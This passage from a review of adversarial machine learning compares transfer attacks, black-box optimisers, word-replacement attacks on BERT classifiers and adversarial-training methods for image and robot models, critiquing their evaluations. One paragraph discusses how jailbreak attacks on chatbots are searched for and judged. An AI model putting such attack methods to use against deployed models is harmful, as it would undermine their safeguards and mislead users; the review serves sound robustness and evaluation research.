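| BSR | Random shuffling and rotation of blocks | 74.0% |
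| L2T | Operations chosen by learned probabilities | 76.4% |
| OPS | Sampled operations and small random changes | 91.2% |

Leaving out ResNet-50 lowers these averages by up to about five points but doesn't change the order.

Wu and colleagues reported that ATTA gained about 12 to 23 points over an attack without transformations, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and ATTA also beat scaled copies. In the benchmark, it gains only 1.9 points and falls well behind scaled copies. ATTA may have done badly in the L2T paper because that rerun weakened it, but in the benchmark it fooled its own surrogate on 99.9% of images. The different surrogate and targets may explain some of the drop.

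AITL still beats using no transformations by nearly 30 points. However, DEM matches AITL's average by resizing the image in several ways, without learning which operations to use. AITL does slightly better on the five defences, averaging 53.6% against DEM's 50.2%.

L2T ranks second among the 19 transformation attacks, so its strong performance also holds up. But it leads BSR by only 2.4 points, compared with seven in its own paper when ResNet-18 was the surrogate. OPS beats L2T by almost 15 points, although the version of OPS described in *The Power of Decaying Steps* never learns which operations to prefer.

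Differences in computation might explain much of this gap. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients an attack computes at each one. Over ten steps, MI-FGSM computes ten gradients, and L2T with ten pairs per step computes 100. OPS would compute 1,010 if it sampled ten operations and ten random changes at each step. The review acknowledges that many recent attacks transfer better by using more computation, and asks researchers to report how much they use. Until they do, an attacker can't use the ranking to choose a method for a fixed amount of computing time.

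The averages also understate the differences between attacks, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including any mistakes the model would make without noise. One defence, a classifier trained to resist pixel noise, mislabelled about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks, so such mistakes probably made up much of every attack's score on it.

L2T looks much stronger in the benchmark's targeted tests, where the noise must produce a chosen wrong label and each attack takes 300 steps. Its success rate averaged 77.6% on the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50. The next best transformation attack, Everywhere, was designed for targeted attacks and averaged 54.0%. BSR averaged 27.0% and OPS 23.7%.

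This may be the best evidence in the benchmark that learning helps. L2T's probabilities can hardly change in ten steps, but 300 steps give it 30 times as many updates. OPS may also do badly for a separate reason, since even on ResNet-50 it produced the chosen label for only 84.4% of images, while L2T did so for all of them. The extra steps also give L2T more draws from its pool, so learning may not account for its whole lead.

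### Seven optimisers with the same budget

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared seven ways of searching for pixel noise when the model returns probabilities but no gradients. One was a standard genetic algorithm. Four were versions of differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The other two were Grey Wolf, which moves candidates towards the best ones found so far, and INFO, which uses weighted averages of candidates.

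Each search tested 500 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 250,000 queries per run. The noise had 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image. All the methods used the same software library's default settings. Each search maximised the classifier's loss minus a weighted penalty for the size of the noise, and Zarzecki and Arabas varied the weight. The success rates below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 20% of its full range.

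| Method | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% | 63.6% |
| SHADE (differential evolution) | 55.8% | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| JADE (differential evolution) | 54.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Basic differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| SADE (differential evolution) | 55.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| Grey Wolf | 10.4% | 62.3% | 79.2% |
| INFO | 53.2% | 53.2% | 51.9% |

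Zarzecki and Arabas rate the genetic algorithm and SHADE best overall because they combined high success rates with relatively little noise. But the ranking depends heavily on the penalty, so a researcher who had chosen a single weight in advance could have reported a different winner. Grey Wolf did far worse than every other method with no penalty, but better than all of them at a penalty weight of 100.

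The results without a penalty suggest that the searches worked badly in that setting. All the successes came in the first recorded trial or round, so the later search added nothing to the random starting noise. The genetic algorithm's success rate was 40 points lower without the penalty than with a penalty weight of 0.1. The attack space and the maximum number of queries were the same in both settings, so the difference must come from how the search used them.

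The sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images. On ImageNet, with half as much noise allowed and a weight of 0.1, the genetic algorithm reached 90% and SHADE reached 80%, which would be a difference of two images.

To test whether the problem has many local optima, Zarzecki and Arabas repeated a simple local search with different random seeds. The runs ended with different noise patterns, some with better scores than others. This is a reason to try global methods, but it doesn't show that they are worth the queries they use. The study didn't compare the seven methods with NES, Square Attack or 250,000 random noise patterns, so it provides little evidence on whether evolution beats other approaches at the same query budget.

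### When simple text attacks do almost as well

In attacks on text, estimated gradients have offered little advantage over much simpler methods. Yoo and colleagues compared search algorithms for word-replacement attacks in 2020. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) added an attack called DiscreteZOO and several simple heuristics to that comparison.

DiscreteZOO represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings are close together. To replace a word, it works as follows:

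1. Sample nearby words and query the model with each one in place of the original.
2. If any of them changes the label, stop and use it.
3. Otherwise, use the changes in the model's scores to estimate which direction raises the loss.
4. Move in that direction and pick the nearest real word.

Berger and colleagues attacked versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that classified film reviews or judged how two sentences were related. They ran the attacks both with and without strict limits. The limits required each replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original and very close to it in meaning, and the whole text to stay similar. The results for film reviews were as follows.

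| Search | Success, strict limits | Queries | Success, no limits | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 |
| Beam search, eight candidates | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.4% | 2,659 | 99.6% | 2,579 |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 33 | 97.9% | 119 |
| Most distant permitted word | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 |
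| Repeated random picks | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 |

Under the strict limits, particle swarm, which moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found, gained 1.4 points over greedy search but used 70 times as many queries. DiscreteZOO did about as well as greedy search. On the sentence pairs, it had the highest success rate, 21.2%, but beam search was close behind at 20.1%.

Under the strict limits, only about a quarter of the words in the attacks' dictionary had any permitted replacement, and those words had 2.6 on average. DiscreteZOO could sample up to ten, so it would often have enumerated every permitted replacement before its estimated gradient could guide the search.

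A rough calculation suggests that trying every combination would also have been practical. A review of 18 words might have five replaceable words with up to three alternatives each. Counting the original, each of those words has at most four options, so the review has at most 4^5 = 1,024 versions. Testing them all would take fewer queries than the genetic algorithm or particle swarm used on average. Reviews with more replaceable words could have many more versions.

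Without the limits, random picks look very efficient, but they damaged the text more. They changed 37.5% of the words on average, compared with 17.8% for DiscreteZOO and 9.2% for greedy search. They could also change the same word repeatedly, which the other methods couldn't. The comparison therefore doesn't control for distortion or the attack space, and an attacker who needs a readable review may have good reason to choose a method that uses more queries.

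Defenders of more elaborate searches can reply that these tests could not show much difference between methods. Almost every method succeeded nearly all the time without limits, and strict limits permitted so few replacements that even a perfect search might not have done much better. Berger and colleagues largely agree, concluding that the models were too easy to fool and the limits too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Suya and colleagues make a similar point about images, where most attacks fool ordinary classifiers almost every time if enough noise is allowed. Halving the noise limit cut some success rates to below 60% and could change which attack did best.

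Search matters more when there are many choices and few of them work, as in the attack on computer code by Yefet and colleagues, where following the gradient did far better than trying random names. But that attack used exact gradients, so it doesn't show that estimated gradients would have done as well.

Fair comparisons are even harder to run on chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that attacks meant to elicit harmful answers usually have no agreed limit on the input, so two methods may be searching very different attack spaces. Researchers often use another language model to judge success, and it may count a harmless answer as harmful because the chatbot didn't refuse. A provider may also update the chatbot unannounced between two tests. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches over text here as close to random search, and say people still find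 stronger attacks by hand. A tester can restore some control by using an open model with fixed weights and a fixed set of permitted edits, but the results may not carry over to the commercial product.

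## Searching for combinations while training a model

Worst-of-10 training is a form of adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly searches for harmful versions of the training images and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on them. The objective is

min over θ of the average over images x of [ max over (c, s) of L(f(T(x; c, s); θ), y) ]

where θ holds the weights of the model f. The inner maximum is the same search as in a one-off test, but the weights keep changing, so the developer has to repeat the search every time an image comes up.

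Suppose the search takes 42 gradients per image. Testing a finished model on 10,000 images then takes 420,000 gradients, while training on 50,000 images for 150 passes takes 315 million, 750 times as many. Developers therefore often choose a search based on how much computation they have available. *StyleAT* (2026), a defence for face-recognition systems, sets the number and size of the attack's steps so that training finishes within a few days.

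### Tuning six perturbations in turn

Hsiung and colleagues trained image classifiers against combinations of five transformations and pixel noise, a method they call generalised adversarial training (GAT). The attack could use each perturbation within set limits.

| Perturbation | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any shift around the colour wheel |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
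| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Brightness | Up to 0.2 lighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Rotation | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Pixel noise | Up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |

The attack tunes one perturbation at a time. It starts from a random setting and repeatedly applies

new setting = old setting + step size × sign of the gradient

pulling the setting back to the nearest limit if it goes too far. With ten steps, the step size for rotation is 2.5 degrees. If the attack starts at 3 degrees and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 5.5, then 8, then stops at 10. It then rotates the picture by that angle and tunes the next perturbation on the rotated picture. GAT takes seven steps for each of the six perturbations, which gives the 42 gradients above.

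Tuning all the settings together was less successful than tuning them in turn, even though tuning them separately can leave a search stuck. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only against pixel noise, attacks succeeded 72.0% of the time with joint tuning and 95.8% with tuning in turn. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that more variables make the optimisation harder. The comparison may also be uneven, because tuning in turn took ten steps for each of six perturbations, or 60 in total, while joint tuning may have taken only ten.

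They also report that tuning the five transformations in turn beat a grid search over them, with much less computation. With ten steps and five random starts for each transformation, their attack computes 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 gradients. A grid of about that size has only three values per setting (3^5 = 243), and ten values per setting would take 100,000 trials. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite with rotations and shifts, but they had only three settings, so a grid of 775 points could be fairly fine.

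### Turning an order into numbers

Since an order has no gradient to follow, Hsiung and colleagues replace it with a scheduling matrix, a table of weights with one row for each place in the order and one column for each perturbation. Every row and every column adds up to 1. A row of (0.7, 0.3) means that the first perturbation has a 70% share of that place. The attack updates the matrix as follows:

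1. For the first place, apply every perturbation separately to the image and average the results using the weights in the first row.
2. Do the same to the averaged image for each later place.
3. Compute the loss on the final image and its gradient with respect to every weight.
4. Add the gradient to the weights and take exponentials, which makes them all positive. Then divide the rows and columns by their sums in turn, 20 times, so that both again add up to about 1.
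5. Read off an order by giving each place to a perturbation with a large weight, using each perturbation once.

Suppose brightness and contrast each start with a weight of 0.5 for both first and second place. If the gradient is +0.3 for putting brightness first and contrast second, and −0.1 for the reverse, adding it to the weights gives 0.8 and 0.4. Their exponentials are 2.23 and 1.49. Dividing each by their total gives new weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, so the attack puts brightness first.

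The gradient is computed on an averaged image that no real order of the perturbations produces. For the earlier pixel with value 0.8, a brightness change of +0.4 and a contrast factor of 0.5 give 0.5 if brightness is applied first and 0.8 if contrast is applied first. Averaging the two perturbations with equal weights at each step gives 0.675. A change that raises the loss on the averaged image may not raise it for either real order.

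Under the published formula, earlier gradients also lose their influence quickly. If the next gradient is zero, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.55 and 0.45, which halves the difference between them. With six perturbations, a small difference shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each update. The latest gradient therefore has by far the most influence on the order, unless the software stores the weights differently.

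### Fixed, random and learned orders

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides a web page where users can see how much order matters by rearranging the same perturbations and watching the image and the model's prediction change. Hsiung and colleagues measured the effect of order on ImageNet by pairing pixel noise with each of the five transformations in both fixed orders. On a model trained against pixel noise, the attack succeeded 3 to 9 percentage points more often when the noise came last, probably because noise added last is fitted to the exact image the model sees, whereas a later transformation would change that image.

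For longer combinations, they compared random orders with learned ones. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | Five transformations, random order | Five, learned order | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel noise only | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
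| GAT, random order | 82.3% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| GAT, learned order | 82.1% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

The attack with learned orders was clearly stronger, and the difference held up over ten repeated runs, but the matrix may not account for all of it. The learned version could run up to five rounds of scheduling, stopping at the first error, so each round gave it another chance to succeed. In the published pseudocode, the random version also draws a new order each round, but the paper mentions the limit of five only for scheduling. Always putting pixel noise last might also achieve part of the gain.

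Learning the order helped much less in training. Against the strongest attack, it raised accuracy from 18.8% to 21.8%, but training took 28 hours instead of 16 on eight GPUs. With a larger network, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 21.9% and training time from 28 hours to 55. Accuracy under the five transformations alone fell from 67.8% to 66.7%. On ImageNet, where training took about three days on 64 GPUs, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders.

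Random orders may work well in training because training uses so many of them. All the images in a batch share one order, and 150 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 2,048 make about 3,700 batches. Random draws would use each of the 720 possible orders about five times on average.

Tuning the strengths mattered far more. Hsiung and colleagues also generated a set of training images with random orders and random strengths, then ran ordinary adversarial training on it. Their best resulting model had 47.5% accuracy when the five transformations were applied in a learned order, compared with 67.8% for GAT with random order on the same kind of network. Part of that gap may come from reusing one fixed set of transformed images, while GAT made new ones throughout training.

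### The price of robustness

On unchanged images, GAT models were less accurate than normally trained ones, by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16.1 points on ImageNet (60.0% compared with 76.1%). Accuracy on ImageNet under all six perturbations rose from zero to only 11.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy on unchanged images happened before GAT began. Because training from scratch was unstable, GAT starts from a model already trained against pixel noise, which scored 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on ImageNet.

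Models trained with GAT were also less resistant to pixel noise than a model trained on noise alone. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.2% for the model trained on noise alone, 38.7% for GAT with random orders and 41.9% for GAT with learned orders. Training on noise alone would therefore be better for a developer who expects mainly pixel noise.

### Choosing the perturbation with a bandit

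Applying many types of perturbation at every training step is slow. A faster approach is to pick one type per step and learn which types are worth picking. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing which of several slot machines to play. Each perturbation type is an arm, and trying it gives a reward.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, used this approach on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. The reward for a type is how much it raises the model's training loss compared with the unperturbed input. At each step, training uses the type with the highest upper confidence bound:

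score of type i = r_i + α × √(ln n / n_i)

Here r_i is the type's reward, n is the number of steps so far, n_i is the number of times training has used the type, and α controls how much to explore. Guo and colleagues set α to 1. The second term is large for types that have been used little, so the rule returns to them in case their rewards were misleading or have changed.

Suppose that after 100 steps, training has used image shifts 90 times with a reward of 0.5 and reworded instructions 10 times with a reward of 0.2. The scores are

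- image shift: 0.5 + √(4.61 / 90) = 0.73
- reworded instruction: 0.2 + √(4.61 / 10) = 0.88

The rule picks the reworded instruction, although rewording has done less harm so far. If the rewards stay the same, the rule picks rewording seven times in a row before going back to shifts.

The researchers tested 17 types of perturbation on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Five types disturb the robot's movements, such as with random noise or sudden spikes. Six disturb the camera image, including dead pixels, blur, rotation and shifts. Three change the surroundings by pushing the robot, adding irrelevant objects or changing the light. The last three reword the instruction or add distracting text. Training applies the type the bandit picks and also adds pixel noise to the image. A separate part of the loss adds the most harmful small change to the movements. These were the success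 rates for π0, an openly available model from 2024.

| Training | No perturbation | Average over 17 types |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0 | 96.0% | 62.6% |
| Input perturbations picked at random | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| RobustVLA without the bandit | 94.9% | 69.3% |
| RobustVLA without the movement noise | 94.9% | 71.7% |
| RobustVLA | 95.5% | 76.6% |

The fairest test of the bandit is to compare RobustVLA with and without it, a gap of 7.3 points, because the version with random picks also lacks other parts of the method. Much of the gain came from a few types of perturbation. Success rose from 62.3% to 92.7% under image shifts, and from 70.7% to 94.4% under image rotation. Without the bandit, the model did worse under shifts than the original π0, which succeeded 74.6% of the time. It isn't clear what selection rule replaced the bandit, so its advantage over a well-balanced random draw may be smaller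 than the gap suggests. The published pseudocode updates the bandit with the loss's sign reversed, which would favour the mildest type, so it is worth checking the code before repeating the experiment.

The most harmful attack isn't always the most useful one to train on. For example, a model can't learn much from a blacked-out image. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, therefore reward an attack for how fast the model is learning to resist it and for how training on it affects resistance to the others. The effect on the others matters because a CIFAR-10 model fine-tuned on single attacks in turn lost more robustness overall than it gained. The paper considers 21 attacks on image classifiers, so running every attack at each step would take roughly 21 times as much work as running one.

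Neither bandit searches over combinations. Eleven of the 17 perturbation types in *RobustVLA* act on the model's inputs, and they form 55 pairs. Rewards for individual types can't show when two mild types do great harm together, as c and d did in the four-operation example. Making every pair an arm would fix this, but training would have to spread its trials over 55 arms instead of 11.

### Training in stages instead

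Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue against training on clean and perturbed inputs together, because clean inputs reward attention to fine detail while perturbed inputs reward ignoring it. Their method trains first on perturbed instructions and then on perturbed images, gradually raising the severity of each, and finishes with clean data only. It draws perturbation types at random from a permitted set rather than searching for the most harmful one.

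On OpenVLA, another openly available robot model, staged training did slightly better than mixing everything together. For the types of perturbation used in training, success was 68.1% against 65.6% on text and 51.3% against 51.1% on images. Staged training without the gradual rise in severity did worse than mixing, so the schedule seems to matter at least as much as the separation. Xie and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients for clean and perturbed inputs. For text, the cosine was 0.092 before training, so the gradients were almost at right angles, and training on one kind of input would have helped little with the other but not hurt it.

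Xie and colleagues also compared their method with RobustVLA on five perturbations, using π0.

| Perturbation | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| Gaussian noise on the image | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Image rotation | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Image shift | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Distracting text | 80.2% | 88.3% |

STRONG-VLA did better on colour and text, and RobustVLA did better on noise. On OpenVLA, RobustVLA scored 60.9% on noise and STRONG-VLA scored 1.0%, a gap that Xie and colleagues attribute to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. The RobustVLA figures are identical to those Guo and colleagues published, so they may not come from a new run under the same conditions. The results cast doubt on whether a bandit is necessary, but they don't isolate its effect, because the two methods also differ in their perturbations and training schedules.

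### Combinations that training never produced

A model may learn to resist the attacks that its training search finds without becoming robust in general. For example, the classifier trained only on pixel noise had an accuracy of 21.3% under the five transformations with learned order, less than half that of a normally trained model. A model can remain weak against combinations omitted from training, and a test that also omits them can fail to reveal the weakness.

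Hsiung and colleagues describe GAT as robust to any combination of the attacks they tested. Those combinations were subsets or new orders of the six perturbations that were all active throughout its training. There is some evidence that GAT learned to resist more than one search. When they replaced a simple pixel-noise attack with AutoAttack, the accuracy of the random-order model fell from 42.7% to 38.7%, and the model trained on noise alone lost about as much.

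The robot studies come closer to testing unseen combinations. Guo and colleagues applied one random input perturbation and one random movement perturbation together, and RobustVLA's success rate was 14.5 percentage points higher than the original π0's. Training handled inputs and movements in separate parts of the loss, so it probably never included such pairs. But the pairs were random, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle the worst pair.

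Xie and colleagues tested four pairings of a text perturbation with an image perturbation. Their pseudocode applies only one perturbation to each training example, so the model had probably not seen these pairings in training. Training raised π0's success on the pairings by 38 to 49 percentage points, but at least one pair barely tested the effect of combining perturbations. Adding gibberish to the end of the instruction reduced the original model's success to 39.0%, and covering parts of the image as well left it at 39.8%. The same pair was a harder test for OpenVLA, reducing its success from 25.8% with gibberish alone to 6.0% with both. Training raised OpenVLA's success on this pair to 32.8%.

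Entirely new types of perturbation were even harder. STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA's average success on unseen text perturbations from 44.9% to 55.8%, but its average success on unseen image perturbations stayed at 68.6%.

Developers can also create combinations of changes that their training images lack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes learning a separate model of each natural change, such as bad weather or poor camera contrast, then applying one after the other during training. This doesn't require photographs that contain both changes, but the developer still has to know which changes to combine. Classifiers trained this way were nearly 25% more robust to two simultaneous changes than the baselines.

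A stricter test would leave some combinations out of training. Six perturbations form 15 pairs, so a developer could train on 12 pairs and attack the finished model with the other three, using a search that was not used in training. If the model were about as accurate on the three new pairs as on the other 12, its robustness would extend beyond the combinations it was trained on.
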